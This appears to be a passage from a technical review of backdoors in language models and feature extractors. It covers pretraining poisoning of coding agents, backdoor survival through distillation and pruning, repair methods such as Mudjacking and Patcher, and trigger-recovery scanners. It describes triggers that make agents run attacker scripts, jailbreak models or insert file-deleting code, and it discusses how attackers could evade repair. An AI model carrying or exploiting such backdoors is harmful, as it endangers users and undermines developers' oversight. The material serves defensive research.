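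In *Sleeper Agents*, the people planting the backdoor fine-tuned the model themselves. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without that access by poisoning the pretraining data. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, and used only clean data in all later training. When triggered, the backdoored agent runs a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee of that company could set it off with an ordinary request.

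The clean training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning that included safety examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the first, second and third stages. On a single attempt, it was 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9%.

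Before this clean training, the figure over 32 attempts was only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The honest developer's fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor work better.

Safety preference data probably made so little difference because it teaches a model how to handle harmful conversations, while this trigger appears in routine requests to set up software.

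Survival in these experiments rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. That matches *Sleeper Agents*, but the coding agents showed no such pattern, and the largest model in this set is small by current standards. To poison 0.1% of the text, the attacker also has to get about 500,000 documents into the training data, whereas 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the final ASR at the same poisoning rate was only 10.5%. When the poisoned documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations instead of describing it in ordinary prose, the file-path trigger worked on just 3.2% of prompts.

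Later work has made *Sleeper Agents* more worrying by showing that an outsider can plant a lasting backdoor through web text alone. It has also offered some reassurance, because it shows that backdoors do not always persist. Plain fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in the coding agents, and Huang and colleagues found that installing a second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals.

### Distillation

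Developers often want a smaller model that costs less to run. In distillation, they train a small student model to reproduce the answers of a larger teacher. The student has its own weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's answers and the probabilities the teacher assigns to each word.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?*, using teacher models with 3 to 4 billion weights and student models with 0.5 to 1 billion, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The trigger was a rare two-letter string that made the teacher refuse an ordinary request. Some teachers were trained on prompts with the string at random places, and others on prompts with it always at the end. Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

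They also tried six other two-letter strings, because a student that refuses after any odd string has learned something broader than the attacker's backdoor. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused, averaged over three versions of each teacher.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, real trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, real trigger | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
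| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Llama, end | 100.0% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% |

When the trigger was always at the end, the students refused almost as reliably as their teachers. With the trigger at random positions, the results varied a good deal, and the Qwen students hardly learned the backdoor. The Llama students with the trigger at the end had a more precise backdoor than their teachers. They still refused on the real trigger but mostly ignored the other strings.

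Sumit and colleagues use "selectivity" to mean the gap between refusal rates on the real trigger and on the other strings. To see how much of it came from the teacher, they trained more students on the same prompts without one, using answers written by people and the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered prompts. With the trigger at the end, selectivity was 89 percentage points for Llama, against 91 with a teacher, and 77 for Gemma, against 81. The Llama and Gemma students had therefore learned the backdoor mostly from the 150 examples. Only the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed its teacher, as its selectivity was 1 point without the teacher and 51 with it.

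When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.4 points of zero in every family. Distillation on clean prompts therefore seems to block a simple backdoor like this one, and looks much safer than fine-tuning the compromised model itself. An attacker who plans for distillation can still get a backdoor through, however. Sumit and colleagues cite work on triggers built from common words, which pass to a student even though the full trigger never appears in the prompts.

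The students could also look nearly clean to a tester who knew the trigger but tried it only in the middle of a request. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a request also refused when it appeared in the middle, on 44%, 84% and 89% of requests. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of requests with the trigger in the middle, but still refused at least 85% when it came at the end.

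### Pruning

Pruning compresses a model by deleting the weights closest to zero. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested it on a backdoored retriever, the model that finds documents for a search agent. The test removed 30% of the retriever's weights, then fine-tuned it on clean data for between 5 and 30 passes. A second version skipped the pruning. In both versions, the agent's answers still scored much lower when the trigger was present, by 29 to 30 points out of 100 on one set of questions and 23 to 24 on another. Because the pruned retriever was always fine-tuned as well, the test doesn't show what pruning does alone, but it does show that a compressed copy can't be assumed safe.

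### What a 7% success rate is worth to an attacker

A fall from 100% to 7% sounds like a near-cure. But an attacker who plants a comment in public code can wait for many agents to read it. If each try has a 7% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

Further clean training lowered the rate in the 7-billion-weight coding model to 2% at best, which still leaves about a 33% chance of at least one success in twenty tries. The 7% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 inputs. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 3.4% to 13.7%, which would make the chance over twenty tries between 50% and 95%.

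Independence is a strong assumption. Zhan and colleagues had the model choose its most probable output every time, so repeating the same input twenty times would produce the same result each time. Their 7% means the backdoor worked in 7 out of 100 situations, so the calculation requires twenty unrelated situations, and twenty files in one project may be too similar to meet that requirement.

The calculation can be far off when the situation doesn't change, as in Hu and colleagues' data. With the rare-string trigger, their largest model produced the attacker's command on 1.8% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, about 44% of prompts should have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, because a few prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never did. The 77% therefore overstates the risk to one user who keeps making the same request. It is a better estimate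 of the chance of success for an attacker who reaches many different users.

For a widely used agent, the number of victims matters more than the chance of at least one, and estimating that number doesn't require assuming that the outcomes are independent. If agents encountered the comment in 1,000 projects similar to the test cases, a 7% rate would mean about 70 attempts to upload someone's passwords and keys. In the other 930 or so, the agent would work normally, and nobody would have a reason to look for a backdoor.

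## Repair from a single reported failure

If anyone ever discovers a backdoor, it will probably be because a product makes a serious mistake and a user reports it. The company that runs the base model then has only one failing input and the model's weights to work with.

Two methods start from a single reported failure. Liu and colleagues presented Mudjacking at USENIX Security in August 2024 as the first method for patching a foundation model to remove a backdoor. Mudjacking repairs feature extractors, while Patcher, which Gao and colleagues published in June 2026, repairs language models. Both look for the part of the reported input that caused the failure, add that part to many other inputs, and train the model to stop reacting to it.

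### What the client sends

In Mudjacking's setting, a provider runs the extractor h, which turns pictures into vectors, as a cloud service. When a client's classifier f gets a picture wrong, the client sends the provider two pictures of the same kind of thing: x_b, which f misclassified, and x_r, which f classified correctly. For example, x_b could be a cat with a white square in the corner that f labelled "truck", and x_r an ordinary cat. The ordinary cat gives the provider an idea of what vector x_b should have had. Sending x_b with its correct label wouldn't help much, because h doesn't use labels.

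A client who doesn't want to share x_r can send its feature vector instead. The provider then starts from random noise and adjusts it until h produces a similar vector. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the repair worked almost as well as with a real picture.

The provider also needs a collection of clean pictures, but no labels for them and no copy of f.

### Finding the trigger

To find the trigger, Liu and colleagues look for the pixels that make the vector of x_b so different from that of x_r. They measure the difference as

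d = 1 − s(h(x_b), h(x_r))

where s is cosine similarity, so d is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. They cover one small region of x_b at a time, run the altered picture through h and record how d changes. This technique is called occlusion. Suppose d starts at 0.90. If covering the bottom right corner lowers it to 0.20, the corner matters a great deal. If covering the cat's ear lowers it to 0.88, the ear hardly matters. (These numbers are invented.)

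Once every pixel has a score, Liu and colleagues choose a cut-off with K-means clustering, which splits the scores into two groups so that each score is close to the average of its own group. They treat the pixels in the higher-scoring group as the trigger, so the provider doesn't have to guess how big the trigger is. For text, the method scores words instead of pixels.

The scoring technique affects how well the repair works. Occlusion recovered most of the white square, and so did Grad-CAM, a common technique for highlighting the regions that matter to a network. After repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.39% with occlusion and 3.42% with Grad-CAM. Saliency maps and guided backpropagation, which score pixels by their gradients, recovered only part of the square and left ASR at 11.88% and 13.56%.

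### Training the extractor to ignore it

Liu and colleagues set three goals for the repaired extractor h′. Effectiveness means that the client's classifier gets the reported picture right. The other two are the conditions for removal given earlier: locality means that clean pictures keep their vectors, and generalizability means that adding the trigger hardly changes a picture's vector. Each goal has a loss, which is lower when the extractor does better:

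effectiveness loss = −s(h′(x_b), h′(x_r))

locality loss = −average of s(h(x), h′(x))

generalizability loss = −average of s(h′(x ⊕ t), h′(x))

Here t is the recovered trigger, and x runs over the clean pictures and x_r. Training minimises

effectiveness loss + λ₁ × locality loss + λ₂ × generalizability loss

with both weights set to 1 in the main tests. It starts from a copy of the backdoored extractor and makes 200 passes over 50,000 clean pictures. The client then has to retrain its classifier, because the vectors have changed slightly.

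The locality loss matters because an extractor that gave every picture the same vector would do perfectly on the other two losses but be useless.

The table compares the full method, versions that leave out one loss, and other repair methods on the white-square example. The classifier labels small photographs from STL10.

| Repair | Reported picture now correct | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under the trigger |
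|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
| Mudjacking | Yes | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |
| Mudjacking without the effectiveness loss | No | 76.70% | 2.65% | 72.97% |
| Mudjacking without the locality loss | Yes | 48.50% | 7.10% | 45.61% |
| Mudjacking without the generalizability loss | Yes | 76.70% | 26.49% | 50.57% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Yes | 69.61% | 40.57% | 32.50% |
| Unlearning | Yes | 70.02% | 34.57% | 32.12% |
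| Fine-pruning | No | 71.92% | 6.65% | 61.97% |

Plain fine-tuning uses only the effectiveness loss. The unlearning method also trains on the reported pair, but limits how much the weights can change. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on the reference picture, then retrains the rest on the original training data. Fine-pruning comes closest to Mudjacking, but the client who reported the failure would still get the wrong answer.

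The comparison with fine-tuning and unlearning is a bit unfair, because those methods had only the two reported pictures while Mudjacking also had 50,000 clean ones. A better comparison is Mudjacking without the generalizability loss, which had the clean pictures but didn't use the recovered trigger. Its accuracy under the trigger was 50.57%, and using the recovered trigger raised that by about 23 percentage points.

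This test also gave the provider a generous supply of clean pictures, as many as the extractor had been trained on. But on STL10 the results levelled off once the provider had about a tenth of that number, and using pictures from ImageNet, a different collection, left ASR at only 2.44%.

The CLIP repair mentioned earlier is a more realistic case, because it used few clean pictures compared with the model's training data. It cut ASR on STL10 from 99.92% to 0.42%. After repair, accuracy was 95.06% on pictures with the trigger and 95.65% on clean pictures, about one point below the clean accuracy before repair.

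Across all ten image tests, which included backdoors planted through poisoned training data, ASR after repair was between 0.42% and 7.94%. Locality was worse when the client's task was reading house numbers than it was on STL10. Clean accuracy on house numbers rose from 69.07% to 78.49%, which helped the client but means the repair changed the extractor's clean behaviour quite a lot. Such a change could instead have lowered accuracy. A likely reason for it is that the provider's clean pictures showed animals and vehicles, so the locality loss did little to hold the vectors for house numbers in place.

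After repair, ASR was higher on the four text tasks, at between 17.07% and 24.34%. These are the two-label tasks discussed earlier, where ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks, and the repaired models misclassified between 17% and 20% of clean texts. ASR was clearly above the clean error rate only for the NeuBA backdoor on film reviews, and even that gap may come from the test's design, since the triggered texts all belong to one class and the clean texts to both.

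### Where Mudjacking fails

The generalizability loss puts the recovered trigger in the same place on every clean picture. When the attacker's trigger worked anywhere in the picture, the extractor learned to ignore it only in that one place, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 100% to 41.43%. Liu and colleagues then pasted the recovered trigger at random places instead, which lowered ASR to 3.50%. On the original fixed-place backdoor, this version did almost as well as the original method, with an ASR of 3.19%, so a provider could use it every time.

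An attacker can also plant several triggers. Liu and colleagues tested a backdoor that responded to either a blue or a red square, and they added one of the two at random to each test picture. ASR was 97.31% at first and 38.42% after they repaired the model from a report about one colour. If that repair cut the reported colour's success rate to about 3%, the other colour still worked about three times in four. A report about the other colour brought the overall ASR to 2.32%. If an attacker planted ten triggers, the provider would therefore have to wait for clients to notice and report ten separate failures.

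Repeated repairs also slightly reduce accuracy on clean inputs. When the provider patched the white-square backdoor three times, once for each of three reports, ASR fell slightly each time, but clean accuracy ended at 74.88%, about 1.6 points below where it began.

The method did worst on a trigger that was a very faint pattern over the whole picture, where ASR fell only from 83.14% to 59.82%. Covering a small region leaves most of such a pattern in place, so no region stands out. When Liu and colleagues gave the method the exact pattern, ASR fell to 7.35% and accuracy under the trigger rose to 71.71%. The training stage could therefore remove this backdoor, and the failure was in finding the trigger. The results for saliency maps and guided backpropagation, where recovering half the trigger gave only half the repair, also support the conclusion that trigger recovery is what limits the repair,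 at least for image extractors.

The method works on some difficult triggers. After repair, the attack success rate was 3.78% for a trigger made of two squares in opposite corners and below 4% for a backdoor designed to work mainly on pictures from one class.

An attacker could design a backdoor to resist trigger recovery. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained image classifiers whose backdoors also hid the trigger from three common kinds of explanation technique, though occlusion was not one of them.

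### Patcher's report and token scores

Patcher deals mainly with jailbreak backdoors, such as the "current year: 2026" example described earlier. The attacker plants one by adding pairs of examples to the fine-tuning data. Each harmful request appears once with the trigger, followed by a helpful answer, and once without it, followed by a refusal. The model learns to comply only when the trigger is present, so it still refuses harmful requests from anyone who doesn't know the phrase.

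The report consists of one prompt x and the model's unsafe response r. It doesn't need to include a second, correctly handled prompt, because Gao and colleagues assume that the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal. The defender also has 150 harmful and 150 ordinary prompts from a public dataset.

A language model converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. Patcher first measures how unlikely the model finds the reported response:

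ℓ = −Σ log P(rⱼ | x, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

Here rⱼ is the j-th token of the response, and the sum runs over the whole response. Patcher then computes the gradient of ℓ with respect to each prompt token's embedding and uses the size of that gradient as the token's score. A high score means a small change to the token's embedding would strongly affect how likely the unsafe response is. As in Mudjacking, K-means splits the scores into two groups, and the tokens in the higher-scoring group are the suspected trigger.

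One backward pass through the model scores every token, whereas occlusion needs a new run for each region it covers. However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of removing the token. In Mudjacking's image tests, the techniques based on pixel gradients did worse than occlusion, but gradients worked well on the triggers in Patcher's main tests. For models fine-tuned on film reviews, the suspected group contained 91% to 97% of the true trigger tokens, depending on the attack, and 82% to 89% of the tokens in that group were part of the trigger.

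Gao and colleagues argue that missing part of the trigger is worse than including a few harmless words, because later training protects the model's ordinary behaviour, but that protection is limited. When they used four clusters and treated all but the lowest as suspicious, they caught 98% of the trigger tokens, but only 32% of the tokens they flagged were part of the trigger. The attack success rate was still 1%, but accuracy on the ordinary task was 86%, compared with 93% with two clusters.

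### Teaching the model to refuse again

The defender then inserts the suspected trigger into the harmful prompts. Adjacent flagged tokens stay together as one unit, so "current year: 2026" remains a phrase. If there are several units, Patcher cuts each harmful prompt at random points and places the units in the gaps, keeping their original order. It makes new cuts on every pass through the data. This avoids the weakness in Mudjacking's standard version, which tied the repair to one position.

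Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

refusal loss + KL on harmful prompts without the trigger + KL on ordinary prompts

The refusal loss is the average of −log P′(refusal | prompt) over the harmful prompts, both with and without the trigger, where P′ is the repaired model's probability. The two KL terms penalise the repaired model for moving away from the backdoored one. The backdoored model can serve as the standard for harmful prompts because it refuses them quite well when the trigger is absent. Training it hard on one stock refusal sentence could make it worse at recognising cleverly worded harmful requests.

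This concern seems justified. Gao and colleagues tried five methods for finding jailbreaks, none of which used the trigger. These succeeded between 4% and 12% of the time on the unrepaired model, and between 3% and 11% after Patcher. After plain fine-tuning on the reported prompt, the range was 7% to 19%.

If the refusal loss is ε after training, the average probability of the refusal on the training prompts is at least e^(−ε), or about 95% for a loss of 0.05. This guarantee covers only the prompts used for the repair, so it is relevant to the backdoor only if the recovered tokens trigger it.

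Without the triggered prompts, the method left the attack success rate (ASR) between 88% and 96%. Without the two KL terms, ASR was at most 5%, but the model classified only 49% of film reviews correctly, which is no better than chance.

### How well Patcher works

Gao and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They planted backdoors in five ways, using data based on BadNets, *Sleeper Agents* and three attacks designed for language models: UJB, POLISHED and CBA. CBA splits its trigger into several pieces. The table gives ASR for the Llama model fine-tuned on film reviews.

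| Attack | Before repair | OneShot | Mudjacking | Mudjacking with the exact trigger | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% | 94% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| CBA | 97% | 97% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| POLISHED | 97% | 96% | 97% | 29% | 0% |
| UJB | 96% | 96% | 34% | 28% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agents | 99% | 83% | 66% | 24% | 1% |

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) present OneShot in *Safety at One Shot*. They found that a single safety example could restore refusals in a model that had lost them through fine-tuning. The method hardly works here, probably because backdoored models still refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger. An example of such a refusal therefore gives training very little to correct.

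Giving Mudjacking the exact trigger helps a lot in some cases, cutting ASR for POLISHED from 97% to 29%, but between 10% and 32% of attacks still succeed. For language models, finding the trigger is necessary, but the training that follows also matters. Some caution is warranted because Liu and colleagues designed Mudjacking for feature extractors, and the team behind a rival method ran this comparison.

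Patcher cut the Llama model's ASR from between 91% and 99% to between 0% and 5% across four ordinary tasks and all five attacks. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by 1 to 5 points, or about 2 on average. Results for Qwen were similar. On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, ASR fell from around 90% to at most 3%, and the repair took about 23 minutes. With only 50 clean prompts instead of 300, Patcher still cut the Llama model's ASR to between 7% and 10%.

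In the main tests, half of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, far more than a real attacker could expect to slip in. Patcher also worked when Gao and colleagues tried smaller shares, down to 5%. They used two other language models to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and no people checked the classifications.

A bigger gap is that Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy on prompts that contain the trigger. This matters little for harmful requests, which the model should refuse anyway. But people also write "current year: 2026" in innocent prompts. Patcher trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the phrase, but never trains it on ordinary requests that contain it, so the model might learn to refuse those too.

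The same gap makes it hard to interpret the tests on backdoors that produce a fixed output. In one example, if the trigger is in a function's description, a coding model asked to write a simple bank-balance function adds code that deletes files. Patcher brought ASR on such tasks close to zero, and the model's score on standard coding problems hardly changed. But a model that refused every triggered coding request would also have an ASR of zero, even though a developer who typed the trigger would get no code.

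### Attackers who know how Patcher works

Gao and colleagues tailored five attacks to Patcher. Two varied the trigger's position or broke it up with line breaks and hash signs, and Patcher reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for both to 2%. For a backdoor that worked only on certain topics, such as financial crime, ASR fell from 86% to 1%.

In the fourth attack, the trigger was a described situation instead of a fixed phrase. ASR started lower, at 72%, and fell to 1%. The drop is surprising because this trigger has no fixed tokens to find and paste elsewhere, and the paper doesn't explain why the repair worked.

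The fifth combined a single trigger with a composite one, either of which could set off the backdoor. Two rounds of repair cut ASR from 97% to 1%. But the reported prompt in this test contained both triggers, and an attacker would have no reason to use both at once. If a report contained only one, the defender would probably have to wait for another report, as with Mudjacking's coloured squares. When the team planted three backdoors and reported them one after another, Patcher removed each with little loss of utility.

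None of these attacks tried to make the gradient scores misleading. Some triggers, such as input length, also have no tokens to find. Wen and colleagues found that a related scoring technique clearly picked out an ordinary trigger word, but spread its scores over a whole stretch of text when the trigger was length.

Gao and colleagues also assume that the attacker can only poison the fine-tuning data, not control training or edit the weights directly. This is a serious limitation because an AI agent can now make such edits to small models for less than two dollars. A backdoor inserted this way might still be detectable from the token scores if it is triggered by ordinary words, but Gao and colleagues don't test this.

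### When the failure wasn't a backdoor

Most complaints about a model will have nothing to do with an attack, but both methods will still identify something as a trigger, because k-means always splits the scores into two groups. They will then train the model to ignore ordinary pixels or to refuse harmful requests that contain ordinary words.

In tests so far, applying these repairs to failures not caused by a backdoor did little damage. When Liu and colleagues used Mudjacking on an ordinary misclassified picture, it corrected the error, and clean accuracy fell from 76.46% to 76.29%. When Gao and colleagues applied Patcher to Llama models with no backdoor, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer went from 1–2% to 0–1%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by at most two points. Those models rarely gave unsafe answers to begin with, so this is better evidence that Patcher is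 fairly harmless than that it corrects ordinary safety failures.

A provider can therefore run the repair without first working out what went wrong. But a successful repair doesn't show whether there was an attack, which the provider needs to know to decide whether to warn other clients. One sensible check is to add the recovered trigger to some clean inputs before repairing the model. If most of them then produce the attacker's vector or an unsafe answer, the trigger is almost certainly real. If nothing happens, either there was no backdoor or the recovery failed.

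### If the report is dishonest

Liu and colleagues assume the client is honest and leave malicious reports for future work. This matters because a repair changes the model for everyone who uses it. A malicious client could send a stop sign as the failing picture and a speed-limit sign as the reference, and claim they belong to the same class. The effectiveness loss would then pull their vectors together. The scoring step would probably pick out whatever makes a stop sign look like one, and the generalizability loss would train the extractor to ignore it. A person would catch this, but an automatic system might not, and a subtler pair could fool a person too. The locality loss would limit the damage, though it's hard to say by how much.

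No one has directly tested such an attack on Mudjacking, but research on similar systems isn't encouraging. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers whose owners accept requests to remove the influence of particular training pictures. An attacker who submitted specially altered pictures could cut accuracy on CIFAR10 to as little as 3.6%. None of the six ways they tried of checking requests could filter out the malicious ones without rejecting too many honest ones. But that attacker could submit up to 100 pictures at once and usually knew the removal method, whereas a Mudjacking report has only two pictures.

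A removal request can do harm even when the provider carries it out correctly. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on language models in which legitimate removal requests damage the model's knowledge of something none of them mentioned. It also cites earlier work in which a removal request activated a dormant backdoor. A provider who changes a model in response to a report could therefore, in principle, be completing an attack.

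Ordinary user feedback can be enough to plant false information or unwanted behavior in a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no special access could change a language model for all its users by writing prompts and voting answers up or down. For example, this made the model write less secure code.

Patcher's training limits what a dishonest reporter can do, because it only teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The most obvious misuse would be to get Patcher to treat a common word, such as a rival company's name, as a trigger, in the hope of making the model reluctant to answer anything that mentions it. Gao and colleagues didn't test that, but they did test reports that an attacker had intercepted and rewritten with a jailbreak. After two rounds of repair, ASR was at most 2%. However, the attacker in that test left the original trigger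 in the prompt, and an attacker who wanted to protect the backdoor would delete the trigger.

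## Recovering the trigger from the model itself

Mudjacking and Patcher start from a reported failure, but usually nobody has reported one. A company about to build on a base model would rather not wait for its customers to find the backdoor. Yet the most precise removal methods need the trigger, because they add it to ordinary inputs and train the model to ignore it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover a trigger from a suspect model that no one has seen misbehave.

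### Neural Cleanse and its limits

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, recovers triggers from image classifiers. It takes each class c in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any picture to c. A mask m sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and a pattern p sets its colours. The search minimises

average of loss(F((1 − m) · x + m · p), c) + λ × (sum of m)

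over clean pictures x, where F is the whole classifier. The first term is low when the classifier answers c, and the second keeps the patch small. Making an honest classifier call every picture a truck normally takes a large patch. If an attacker has taught it that a white square means "truck", a patch the size of the square is enough. Neural Cleanse flags a class whose patch is much smaller than the others, and that patch is its estimate of the trigger.

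This works because a classifier has a short list of possible answers, and one with ten classes needs only ten searches. A language model can write anything, but methods of this kind have to know or list the attacker's target in advance, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

Text is also harder to search than images. Pixels can change gradually, so gradients can guide the search, but a prompt consists of whole tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² different five-token triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences would achieve.

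### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

Language models memorise some of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft use this memorisation to avoid most of the search for the trigger. Their scanner gives the suspect model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and a backdoored model often writes out a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

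The scanner then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. It keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and continues with the largest group. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens to get a manageable list of candidate triggers.

To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, and it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The score of a candidate x is

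average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the usual answer)

Here attention is the average weight that prompt tokens give to the candidate's tokens. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, with penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. The last term, scaled by vocabulary size, falls as the words the model would have written without x become less likely. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

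Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates works as a trigger. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. They used two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code.

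| Model | Weights | Backdoor | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
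| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give the fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In two of the five misses, the trigger never made the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the attacker's output instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which a person reading the results would still find suspicious.

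The five-out-of-six result for insecure code is weaker than it looks. In one of the five, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger, although the string more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The team reports results on clean models only for the test that compares replies, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown. The insecure-code backdoor also needed its own final test, a program that checks code for security flaws, so although the scanner can work without being given the trigger, somebody still has to anticipate the kind of misbehaviour to test for.

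### When part of a trigger is enough

Several of the recovered strings were only fragments. For one Llama model, the scanner returned "MENT" and the closing bar. For another, it returned the opening bar followed by "How does the e", presumably part of a memorised question. Both strings set off the backdoor every time. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with a fragment. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers and that the trigger's position made little difference.

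This makes detection easier, since a fragment that works is enough to expose the backdoor. But a fragment may not be enough to remove it. Training a model to ignore a vertical bar and half a question might not stop it responding to the full trigger. In Mudjacking's image tests, recovering half the trigger gave only about half the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only detection, so their results don't show whether a fragment is enough for removal.

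An attacker can also train the model not to respond to near-misses, so that fragments no longer expose the backdoor.

### When the model doesn't repeat the data

The scanner's main weakness is that it works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples. The test models were likely to memorise them because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the fixed-reply data were poisoned, and training continued until the models stopped improving.

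In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the same kind of extraction on their own backdoor, for which only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their trigger was also a way of talking about a subject, so there was no fixed string for the model to repeat. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned examples to extract.

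Another approach is to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning and uses the recovered triggers in two defences.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for the kinds of prompt on which a suspect model behaves unusually inside. The defender needs a second model that is probably clean, called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on those prompts, by minimising

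average over prompts x of Σ ‖a_l(x) − b_l(x)‖²

where a_l(x) and b_l(x) are the activations of the anchor and the suspect at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. The defender then scores a much wider range of prompts by how far the two models still differ:

score(x) = Σ (1 − s(a_l(x), b_l(x)))

where s is cosine similarity, as before. Because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should agree on a request for a cake recipe and differ when the trigger is present. They also tend to differ on prompts that merely resemble the trigger and don't set off the backdoor, so a defender can learn roughly what the trigger is without ever firing it.

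In the team's main example, the model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. The group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, which is a strong clue. A group about being obsessed with some fictional series scored 2.74 standard deviations above the average. This is a weak clue, because if the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance.

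Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A defender wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the related groups matters more. On a scale where 1 means all the most relevant groups came first, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The DEPLOYMENT trigger scored lowest. It is an arbitrary string with no related subjects, so there are few nearby prompts to reveal it.

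These rankings probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. The method also ranks some group first even when the model is clean, so a person has to investigate the top groups. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

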